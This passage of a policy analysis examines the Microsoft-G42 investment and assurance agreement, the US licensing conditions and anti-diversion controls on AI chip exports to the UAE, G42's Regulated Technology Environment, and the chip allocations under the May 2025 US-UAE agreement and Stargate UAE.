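The size of Microsoft's stake in G42 is not publicly known. The companies did not disclose it in 2024, Xiao declined to discuss financial terms, and Microsoft gave no percentage when it confirmed the $1.5 billion investment in November 2025. Without a percentage or a valuation, outsiders cannot tell whether the cash itself compensated G42 for the equipment it scrapped. It did so only if Microsoft paid more than the shares were worth, since otherwise G42's owners gave up at least as much value as they received.

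G42 also doesn't seem to have needed the money. Its executives told CSIS they wanted a partnership agreement and were not at first looking for capital. Microsoft's executives said G42's plan for a large data centre in Kenya persuaded them to invest, because it showed how the Emiratis could open markets where Microsoft had little presence. A month after the deal, the two companies announced an initial $1 billion for digital projects in Kenya.

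The board seat let Microsoft see and influence G42's plans but hardly gave it control, since Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman and the published terms mention no veto. It was a much smaller step than the American ownership Washington would seek in 2026. Moving to Azure may have limited G42 more than the board seat did. A company that runs its data and products on one provider's cloud has to rewrite software and retrain staff to leave, and Microsoft officials told CSIS that this could "lock" the UAE into American technology. CSIS was sceptical, because well-funded AI companies often work with several clouds. G42 was also buying chips from Cerebras and Qualcomm and designing its software to run on different makes. This made it less dependent on any one supplier, but these suppliers were American too, so it would have helped G42 little in a dispute with Washington.

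The companies have also not disclosed how much G42 would spend on Azure, so an unknown part of the $1.5 billion may have flowed back to Microsoft as cloud fees. The announcement doesn't give each company's share of the developer fund. The fund is hard to count as a concession because the UAE wanted trained developers and Microsoft wanted developers trained on its products.

### The assurance agreement, term by term

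The investment came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a binding agreement between Microsoft and G42. The companies drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, but the two governments made no direct agreement with each other on transferring sensitive technology.

Microsoft has published the subjects the agreement covers, but the detailed terms come from the press, mainly from interviews with Microsoft executives in Reuters' May 2024 article *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*.

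| Subject | Reported term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Both companies meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks | Published by Microsoft |
| Future rules | G42 complies with US regulations as they change | Microsoft executives, in Reuters |
| Chinese equipment | G42 strips it from its operations | New York Times, relayed by Reuters |
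| Customers | G42 checks who is using Microsoft's technology and does not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | Microsoft executives, in Reuters |
| Surveillance | G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance | Semafor, relayed by CSIS |
| Other governments and militaries | G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with them | Semafor, relayed by CSIS |
| Audits | Compliance follows auditing standards; Pentagon contractors reportedly test the data centres that Microsoft operates | First part published by Microsoft; second from Semafor, relayed by CSIS |
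| Penalties and disputes | Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | Microsoft, in Reuters |
| Second phase | Advanced chips and model weights may follow, if the Commerce Department approves | Brad Smith, in Reuters |

Some of these terms went further than American law did at the time. US regulators had proposed but not enacted a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers, and no regulation restricted the export of AI models. Washington could get G42 to accept such limits by contract without waiting for Congress or a rulemaking. The clause on future rules is especially open-ended because G42 accepted obligations that Washington could write later.

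The permission and surveillance terms limit what G42 can do for its own state. Sheikh Tahnoon runs the UAE's national security, yet the company he chairs would need an American firm's permission to share this technology with another government's army. The surveillance ban is justified by DarkMatter's history, but it is hard to enforce. Software that matches faces or sorts messages can serve a hospital or a secret police force, so Microsoft would have to know what a customer was doing with it. The ban presumably would not cover G42's use of other suppliers' technology.

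Arbitration is a private hearing before judges whom the parties help to choose. Holding it in London means Microsoft doesn't have to go to the Emirati courts to sue a company that belongs to the ruling family's business empire. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award under a 1958 treaty, which is why Microsoft could tell Reuters that it would be able to seize G42's assets in many places. The size of the possible penalties is not public. A modest fine would do little to deter a company with G42's backing, and the threat of losing Microsoft's technology probably matters more.

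The second phase mattered most to G42 and most worried its critics. Model weights are harder to protect than chips because a thief can copy them without removing anything from the building. Smith told Reuters that weights could not yet be encrypted while in use and that promising methods were at least a year away. In the meantime, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted area inside a data centre for the chips and weights. Smith gave no firm timeline for the second phase. Raimondo told the New York Times that the April deal did not itself authorise any transfer of AI models or processors to G42.

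### The objections in Congress

Members of Congress who favour a hard line on China began to object within weeks (The Circuit, *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal*, 2024). Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May that the administration had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. On 10 July, two days after the Lunate story, he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Their main requests were for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before the partnership went further, and a briefing on the safeguards before the second phase. They wrote that this phase would need "significantly more robust" protections than the first (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

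The letter alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls, but it did not name those entities. It also noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed cooperation on AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing. An aide to the China committee mentioned past connections between G42 staff and DarkMatter, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024).

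Chhabra had made the White House's case at a public event in June, calling the deal a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei, as quoted by Lim (2024) in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. The administration was blander in its formal reply to the letter, saying that it was in regular dialogue with Congress and looked forward to more. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, told Bloomberg (2024) that the two countries had made "substantial progress" on controlling critical technologies.

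The two sides were partly arguing about different phases. In the first phase, Washington got Huawei out of much of G42 and sent no restricted chips or weights in return, so Chhabra's defence holds up well. Most of the danger lay in the second phase, where McCaul and Moolenaar had the stronger case. G42 had already promised to remove Huawei, so that was no longer a sufficient argument, and Washington could wait and ask for stronger safeguards.

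G42 had to wait for chips. Officials had been slow to approve licences for months, and some at the Pentagon doubted that G42 would fully break with China. The first reported approval of Nvidia H100s under the partnership came in late 2024, for a facility that Microsoft operated. Hostility in Congress may have helped American negotiators, who could tell Abu Dhabi that they needed more concessions to satisfy legislators they did not control. Congressional staff from both parties visited the UAE that summer, and a Republican aide told Bloomberg that one aim was to impress on the Emiratis that they had to honour their commitments. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting the assurance agreement and changed it in response.

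### What G42 lost and gained

G42's largest visible loss was the scrapped hardware, while it lost almost nothing by transferring shares to Lunate. Compliance was a continuing expense. One G42 executive told CSIS that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that the company was losing customers to less restricted rivals. The complaint is plausible, since customer checks and security controls cost money and some customers would rather avoid them, though an executive who wants lighter rules has reason to make it.

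G42 also lost bargaining power, though this was less visible. While it ran Huawei equipment, it could threaten to buy more, and removing the equipment made that threat much weaker. The threat had limited value anyway, because China could not produce advanced chips in the numbers G42 wanted. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were willing to decouple mainly because they thought American technology was better. Washington therefore won the concession largely because of its technical lead, and it would have had to offer more if Chinese industry had been stronger.

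G42 also made its concessions while Washington was still withholding the licences it most wanted. It reportedly sold its Chinese holdings in November 2023 and spent much of 2024 removing hardware. Promising to remove equipment in stages as licences arrived would have protected G42 better. Perhaps it asked for this and Washington refused, but no such demand has become public. Emirati officials seem to have learned from G42's experience. One told CSIS that the government hesitated to decouple further until the United States explained what it would take to get a better export classification.

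G42, in turn, avoided the Entity List and gained a powerful American ally with its own reasons to lobby for chip licences. Microsoft also became a partner for selling AI services in Africa and Central Asia, and a major tenant. CSIS reports that G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts, enough for nearly 100,000 H100 chips. These benefits may well have been worth more than the old Huawei machines, in which case G42 made a good trade from a weak position.

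The hardware removal comes closer than any other term to clear evidence of American leverage. It was expensive, G42 probably didn't want it, and slow licensing put pressure on the company to agree. The main reason for doubt is G42's claim that it had been turning away from Chinese companies since 2022, but its dealings with BGI in 2023 and its later statement about American constraints weaken that claim.

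### Microsoft as Washington's enforcer

Chhabra said in June 2024 that the way the United States would enforce such assurances would "vary by context". He said it might use diplomacy, or rely on pressure from an American vendor that wanted to keep working with the US government. Microsoft was such a vendor, and unlike the Commerce Department, it had people inside G42's data centres, a seat on the company's board and a contract with penalties.

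Microsoft's interests only partly matched Washington's, however. Microsoft owned shares in G42, sold it cloud services and relied on it for buildings, so a penalty large enough to hurt G42 would also have reduced the value of Microsoft's investment and soured relations with a customer. Microsoft would have had strong reason to act on a serious breach, such as Chinese engineers training models on restricted chips, because its export licences everywhere could be at risk. It would have been tempted to settle a small or ambiguous breach quietly. Its November 2025 account of the agreement describes a "strong compliance infrastructure" but mentions no penalties or disputes, which could mean that G42 complied or that any problems stayed private.

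A scathing US government report had recently criticised Microsoft's cybersecurity failures, and TechCentral reports that these failures had added to fears about the partnership.

The government kept its strongest power, which was licensing. When asked about the deal, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that any restricted chips still needed a licence. But Smith described the provisions for Raimondo's approval as "informal", adding that with this secretary it was clear where she stood. Such an arrangement depends on who holds the office, so it gave Microsoft and G42 little protection against the next secretary. It also gave Congress no published standard for judging whether the companies had done enough.

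## How did the security and anti-diversion conditions on the chips work?

BIS approved chip exports to the UAE through individual licences, each covering named parties and a set quantity. It attached conditions on who could enter the data centre, who could use the chips and what the owner had to report. BIS has not published those conditions, and the most detailed account comes from unnamed sources who described Microsoft's 2024 approval to a news outlet.

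### One shipment, step by step

Suppose that in 2024 Microsoft wanted to send Nvidia chips to a data centre it ran in the UAE. It would apply to BIS and list the chips, their value, their intended use and everyone who would receive or use them. BIS's regulation on processing licences, *Part 750*, gives the bureau nine days to check the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department doesn't reply in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

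If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. It has five days to make each appeal, and the senior committee and the board each have 11 days to decide. The full sequence adds up to 90 days (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5), which is also the overall limit.

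The limit protects applicants less than it seems to, because the clock can stop while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, checks the buyer's reliability or waits for assurances from the buyer's government. These were the disputed points in the Gulf, so Washington could hold an application for many months without breaking its own rule. BIS took an average of 62 days to process roughly 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Semiconductor companies reported longer waits even for close allies, averaging 76 days in the first half of that year for destinations such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Shortly after the Trump administration took office, licensing officers also received instructions to temporarily suspend all processing.

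*Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, found that the departments that review licence applications lacked ready access to all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials also told the auditors that BIS had sometimes removed conditions the departments had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms, though Commerce accepted the recommendation to consult first. The audit covers export licences in general and does not show that anyone weakened a UAE licence, but it suggests that the Pentagon, where some officials doubted G42, could not be sure the final licence would include the conditions it asked for.

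An approved licence normally lasts four years and covers a fixed quantity and dollar value. The exporter holds the licence and is responsible for its proper use. For chips going to its own site, Microsoft held the licence and also controlled the building. For chips sold to G42, the American seller would hold the licence and have to tell G42 in writing which conditions applied to G42.

BIS has the most control before the chips arrive. It can revoke a licence without notice and order the return of a shipment in transit. After delivery, revoking the licence stops further shipments but leaves the installed chips where they are. BIS then has to rely on the owner's reports and on post-shipment verification, in which an official visits to check that the chips are in the right place and used by the right party.

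A breach can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS's *Penalties* lists the maximum administrative penalty as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an illegal $500 million chip sale could cost the seller $1 billion. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has argued that the maximum fines are too low. For a company like G42, a fine would probably matter less than a denial order, which bars other businesses from supplying it with anything subject to American export rules.

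### Four routes to the chips and the models

The simplest form of diversion is theft. Guards, cameras and locked halls make theft harder, and an accurate inventory helps detect it. Stealing chips from a working data centre would be hard anyway, because Nvidia's GB300 chips often come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne. Redirecting a shipment before installation would be easier, so records of what arrived, when and who received it matter at least as much as guards.

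A Chinese company can also rent chips over a network without possessing them. The 2024 licence for the Microsoft-run site therefore prohibited training models there for people from Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). To enforce such a ban, the operator has to find out who each customer is and who controls it, since a shell company registered in Dubai could pass a careless check. Usage records help because training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and an obscure firm that suddenly wants that much capacity should attract attention.

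The reported ban covers training but not inference (running an already trained model). Unless another condition covered inference, a Chinese company could have used the site to run models for its customers, which also takes a great deal of computing power.

Insiders are the third risk, because an employee with the right access can copy files or approve a false customer. Axios' sources said Microsoft had to keep out personnel from D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List, and one source added people under Treasury sanctions. For China, the restrictions covered people in the country, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered there. It is unclear whether a Chinese citizen working for a European firm in Abu Dhabi could enter, since that depends on whether the rule went by employer or nationality.

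Cybersecurity protects the model weights from theft over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has one terabyte of weights. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in a little over two hours. An operator that reviews its logs weekly would discover the theft too late, so useful monitoring has to raise an alarm during the transfer.

Later approvals covered more powerful chips, but the public knows less about their conditions. Microsoft wrote that its September 2025 licences rested on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", and Smith spoke of "very strict conditions", according to Varma, in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. In November, when G42 and Humain won approval to buy chips in their own names, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the sales conditional on "rigorous security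 and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about these requirements, which suggests some details were still open at the time. The Middle East Institute called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements.

One reason for secrecy is security, since a full list of the controls would help a thief. But secrecy also strengthens Washington's position in its next negotiation. A host that does not know what G42 accepted cannot ask for the same terms, or tell whether a demand that an official calls standard really is.

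### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs controlled American chips under a set of security rules it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). The company says it keeps regulated systems separate from the rest of its infrastructure, limits physical and network access, screens staff and logs activity continuously. It also says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments and in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use.

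When the November 2025 approval came, G42 said that the RTE would govern the new chips and that it was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, as quoted in Dubai Eye 103.8's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42 did not say that BIS had inspected and certified the system, and the Commerce Department's own statement did not mention it. American officials probably did examine the RTE, since G42 could hardly have won the licence otherwise, but how closely is unknown.

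G42 later announced that it intended to add two more controls. One would verify the location of each chip. The announcement doesn't specify a method, but a common proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. A chip in China could not answer a server in Abu Dhabi that quickly. The other control would use cryptography to track how much work the chips do, down to the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model processes. This might reveal a large unauthorised job even if the chip had never been moved.

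Jacob Helberg, the senior economic official at the US State Department, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, has been more sceptical about tracking features in general. He said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that chip companies weren't ready to build them in and that false alarms would waste investigators' time. He preferred paperwork, inspections and better knowledge of the supply chain. His objection has less force for a few large data centres than for chips scattered among thousands of buyers, because an inspector can investigate an alarm at a known site fairly quickly. A more serious problem is that G42 would run the system that monitors it, so doubters would have reason to trust its readings only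 if BIS could check them without relying on the company.

### The validated end-user programme

BIS created another route in October 2024. Its rule in the Federal Register (2024) allowed a data centre to become a "validated end user", after which suppliers could ship chips to it without a separate licence each time. The programme was open to any country that needed a licence for advanced chips, except those in Group D:5. The application was demanding:

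- The company had to list current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on American blacklists.
- It had to describe its guards, staff access, network, cybersecurity and suppliers, and show how it would keep prohibited technology out.
- Its government had to give Washington assurances that the technology would be used safely.
- It had to accept on-site reviews by American officials.
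- Twice a year, it had to report its chip inventory, who had received the chips and when, how it was using the computing power, and what each customer was doing with it.

An approved company could move the chips only between its approved sites, even within its own country. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval.

In January 2025 the Biden administration made the programme central to its plan to ration chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that an approved company from a country such as the UAE could have installed 633 million units of total processing performance (about 127,000 Nvidia A100s) in early 2025, rising to about 5 billion (about a million A100s) by 2027. Buyers without approval would have had to share the equivalent of about 158,000 A100s across the whole country. In return, the approved company would have had to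 exclude certain Chinese equipment, prove that China had no stake in it or influence over it, and follow American limits on investment in Chinese technology. Hughes Hubbard describes this as voluntarily accepting American jurisdiction.

The documented shipments to the UAE did not use the programme. Microsoft describes its approvals under both presidents as export licences, and G42 received its own authorisation in November 2025. The Trump administration had abandoned the rationing plan in May 2025, which removed much of the incentive to join the programme. BIS said the export regulations would list any approved site by name, but its July 2026 account of how its rules had treated the UAE until then mentions none. The programme still shows what security BIS considered adequate, and G42's RTE has many of the same features.

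BIS can withdraw advance approval. Under an older version of the programme, it had let South Korean and Taiwanese companies bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licences. In September 2025 it announced the end of that arrangement, and the companies again needed licences, even though they came from friendly countries and had already built the factories.

### Did the controls work?

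None of the cases that BIS highlights in its latest annual report involves the diversion of chips from a licensed Emirati data centre. That is mildly reassuring about Microsoft's sites, which had been receiving chips since the Biden administration. It is little evidence that the controls work for G42's own chips, because the company had received only a first batch by July 2026.

Large-scale smuggling is possible elsewhere. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China. BIS says the defendants used front companies in Southeast Asia. In January 2025 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed person, that organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore.

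A trader in a Dubai free zone could bypass G42 altogether by buying servers through a front company, lying about the destination and sending them on. The guards and cameras in G42's data centres would not detect this. The licence conditions protect chips that have arrived at a known site, so they do not address cases like Super Micro's, in which chips allegedly never reached their declared buyers. The 2022 intelligence about G42 and China's military predates the chip licences.

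BIS needs inspectors and help from Emirati customs to catch traders who divert chips. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and in a July 2026 Federal Register notice it calls the country a "regional leader" in trade controls. BIS wrote that notice to justify looser rules, so the praise is not independent evidence. The notice also gives no figures for Emirati seizures or prosecutions, which would have made the case more convincing.

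Inspection capacity is limited. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, an average of 25 per country across all controlled goods, and all but 54 took place after shipment. Between 2013 and 2024, its licensing positions rose only from 217 to 218, while its enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247. Congress later approved a 23 percent increase in the bureau's 2026 budget, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

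These numbers matter less for a large data centre than for a network of traders, because an inspector can account for thousands of chips in one visit. But counting racks doesn't show who used the chips remotely the month before. To find that out, BIS needs usage logs and customer records, and people with the time and skill to examine them. It has promised to monitor G42's compliance "on an ongoing basis" but has not announced how many people will do it or how often they will visit.

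Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have no access to the licences, usage reports or audits. Microsoft answers doubts by citing its compliance staff, industry auditing standards and consultations with Congress. G42 points to the RTE. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, argued in July 2026 that the UAE's better export status would itself strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). They may all be right, but they are asking the public to trust the parties that gain from the sales. BIS could publish how many inspections it has made at Emirati data centres and how many violations it has found without revealing information that would help a thief.

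### Which controls cost the UAE something

Some of these measures were ordinary precautions for anyone who owns expensive chips or rents them to American AI companies. Others served mainly Washington.

| Control | Cost to the UAE | Would it probably have adopted it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and inventories | Low | Yes, to protect expensive equipment |
| Cybersecurity and logging | Moderate | Mostly, because customers want their data and models protected |
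| Staff restrictions | A smaller pool of workers | Background checks, yes; bans by country, no |
| Customer checks and the ban on Chinese training | Lost sales and slower sign-ups | Basic identity checks, yes; the ban, no |
| Reports to BIS and American inspections | Less control over sensitive information | No |

Staff restrictions were an easily overlooked burden on the UAE, where foreigners make up most of the population. Group D:5 extends well beyond China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 23 countries in it, including Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Sudan, all of which send workers to the Gulf. Under a strict reading, the 2024 licence would have barred a Lebanese engineer with years of experience in Abu Dhabi from the building. An American data centre would also face some limits on foreign staff, but it could hire from a much larger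 pool of citizens.

Of the conditions, reporting probably intruded most on Emirati sovereignty. Emirati ministries are among the intended customers for the country's AI data centres. If G42's reports resembled those in the validated end-user programme, American officials could learn which agencies were using the chips and roughly what for. Few governments would volunteer that information about their own security services. But the exact content of G42's reports is secret, so Abu Dhabi may have negotiated an exception.

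Compliance also brought benefits. A Microsoft executive told Semafor (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025) that meeting the cybersecurity and physical security demands laid the groundwork for later licences, possibly including G42's. G42 hopes to offer its system as a model for other countries, which would make part of what it spent on compliance a selling point. The bans on Chinese customers and on staff from certain countries, along with reporting to a foreign government, still look like real concessions.

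G42's future behaviour may show which controls it wanted for its own reasons. Under BIS's rules, a foreign buyer is no longer bound by a licence's conditions once it could receive the same goods without a licence. BIS lifted the licence requirement for named buyers in July 2026, which seems to have released G42 from the conditions on chips it already had, unless the new exemption or a separate agreement kept them in force. If G42 drops a control it no longer has to maintain, the control was probably a concession. But G42 has good reason to keep all its controls at least until April 2027, when its exemption is due to expire.

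## What did each side get from the May 2025 agreement?

The UAE got American backing for a giant data centre campus and the prospect of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The United States got promises of matching investment, and American companies were to run most of the chips. Washington then took six months to grant G42 a licence, and G42 waited almost a year for its first chips. The licence covered about a third of what G42 had expected to buy each year.

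### What the governments published and what the press reported

The two governments signed the agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, G42 would build a 5-gigawatt campus, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, on 10 square miles, and American companies would operate the data centres. The department said the computing capacity was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that run very large cloud data centres.

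According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The White House linked the agreement to the UAE's March 2025 pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

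Neither release gave a number of chips. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) first reported one, citing unnamed sources. It said the administration was considering 500,000 chips a year until 2027, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025) added that the arrangement might last until 2030. Both reports said the terms could still change. A working group was to define an advanced chip later, which mattered because each new generation of chips is much more powerful than the last. The 500,000 is therefore best read as the most Washington planned to allow each year, and nothing public obliges it to approve that many.

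### How far 500,000 chips would go

Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 500,000 chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, and G42's 100,000 would need about 290 megawatts.

Other estimates are lower. The analyst firm TrendForce, cited by Gulf Today (2025), puts a server with 72 of these chips at about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts a chip. That figure covers only the servers, so it probably leaves out some of the power for cooling. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the RAND research institute quoted by Economy Middle East, calculated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or one for every 2 kilowatts. On these figures, a year's imports would need about 1 gigawatt and G42's share about 200 megawatts. Depending on the estimate, 500,000 chips a year would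 fill the whole campus in roughly three and a half to five years.

NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that at one point before Trump's trip, Washington planned to allow about 100,000 chips a year. G42's fifth of the new total was as large as that. Some American officials thought Washington had got too little in return for the increase, especially on China.

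David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the larger sales by arguing that China was catching up and that the United States had to win partners quickly. But Huawei was offering customers in the UAE only a few thousand of its Ascend 910B chips, an older model, plus remote access to better systems in China. Huawei had won little business there by July 2025. The UAE therefore had a poor alternative to American chips, though it could still benefit from Sacks's belief that Chinese suppliers would soon offer more.

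### Stargate UAE

G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. According to the launch announcement on the UAE president's website, Cisco will provide security and network connections. SoftBank is also a partner, but the announcement doesn't specify its role. South Korea has since agreed to help build the power grid.

The launch partners did not say who owned the chips at Stargate UAE. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centre construction through satellite images and company statements, thinks it is probably G42. Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, they should count towards its fifth of the 80/20 split, even though Americans run them. Filling a gigawatt would then have taken three and a half to five years of G42's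 quota. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a full gigawatt by about January 2028, so under the quota an American company would probably have had to own many of the chips. The problem became less pressing in July 2026, when Washington dropped the licence requirement for G42.

OpenAI will run its models at the site. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company says it will help the UAE use OpenAI tools in government, energy, health care and education. G42 says its own chips will also serve hyperscalers and developers of AI agents. The UAE will host a great deal of computing power, but many Emirati users will reach it through a service that OpenAI or Oracle can change or withdraw.

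Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. Khazna had finished both by 8 December 2026, and Telecompaper reports that the site is entering commissioning, the testing of equipment before normal use. The partners had promised the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, which left them about three weeks.

The rest of the gigawatt will probably be late. Epoch AI's projection assumes eight more 100-megawatt buildings, each taking about a year and a half, like the first two. But Telecompaper reports that the builders are only now mobilising for the next phase. If work on all eight buildings started in December 2026 and took as long, they would be ready in about June 2028.

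### What Washington licensed and what arrived

| Date | Recipient | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | In the UAE |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300s | Licensed |
| Reported October 2025 | Oracle and other American operators | Several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips | Licensed; number not public |
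| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
| May 2026 | G42 | A "first batch" | Delivered; number not public |

Microsoft's numbers look larger than they are because they are given in A100s, an old chip. A GB300 does roughly eight times as many 16-bit calculations per second, so the September licences probably cover about 7,500 GB300s, around a fifth of what G42 won two months later.

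The October licences may have been much bigger. At an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 60,000 chips. That total may include Microsoft's September licences, so adding the two could count some chips twice. NDTV reports that the approvals covered only American companies operating in the UAE, not local buyers such as G42.

G42's own approval covered 35,000 chips, which is 35 percent of its reported yearly share and 7 percent of the 500,000 for the whole country. If the quota had started in 2025 as planned, G42 could have bought 200,000 chips by the end of 2026. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that the company had secured what it needed for the first phase of the campus. But 35,000 chips would use only 70 to 100 of the first 200 megawatts, so the rest presumably have to come from American operators'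 licences or later purchases. Talal Al Kaissi of G42 told Semafor that the campus would require "a lot more".

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery of Nvidia chips on 8 May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many chips were delivered, but said more were on the way.

### Why the licences took so long

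One explanation for the delay is that the Commerce Department was waiting for Emirati money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal story that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments before he approved Nvidia's licences. A White House spokesman replied that Lutnick and Sacks were "working diligently", which neither confirms nor denies the claim. The NDTV report offers better support, citing an unnamed American official who said that the first licences followed "concrete plans" for a matching amount of Emirati investment. The timing of later permits would also depend partly on those plans.

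Others blamed doubts about G42. In July 2025 Middle East Eye reported that officials were still weighing whether to sell chips directly to a company owned by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon. Some officials also thought the May agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough. The presidents had already announced the campus when the partnership's working group first met, but the group was still discussing the protections "needed to unlock advanced AI chip exports", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

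Ordinary licensing delays probably contributed too, since semiconductor licences were taking an average of 76 days even for close allies. G42 got its approval 188 days after the agreement, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the date of its licence application isn't public.

The investment and security explanations are compatible. Emirati investment plans would explain why Washington began issuing licences in the autumn, but not why Oracle got one before G42. Officials' distrust of G42 better explains that order. A few weeks after Trump's trip, Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator", a condition that Oracle met and G42 did not.

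The harm done by the delay is also uncertain. The first two campus buildings were only partly built when G42 got its licence in November 2025, and they were not finished for another year, so chips delivered in the summer of 2025 could not have gone there. But G42 could have installed them elsewhere, and without a licence it was harder to plan or to secure a place in Nvidia's order book. Emirati officials complained about the pace.

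### The 80/20 split

Giving American companies four-fifths of the chips left the UAE with less control but also saved it money, because those companies pay for their own equipment. Abu Dhabi wanted such tenants anyway. Microsoft, for example, expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including more than $10 billion on data centres and other infrastructure.

The remaining fifth was not obviously a bad result for G42. Just Security describes 100,000 chips a year as the number the company had sought, and Hawkins and colleagues report that the deal would have let G42 buy around four times as much computing power as it could have under Biden's rationing plan. The percentage split understates what G42 got, because Washington had raised the total fivefold and most of the increase could go to American companies without reducing G42's allocation.

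The split is better evidence that Washington cared about who controlled the chips. Washington enforced its preference for American control by licensing American operators first. It later relaxed that preference somewhat by letting G42 buy chips in its own name, although an American company could still operate them.

### The matching investment and the $1.4 trillion

The matching promise has three public versions. The White House version matches data centres by size and power. In the draft that Malay Mail describes, G42 would build one similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home. NDTV describes a dollar-for-dollar match between Emirati investment and chip shipments.

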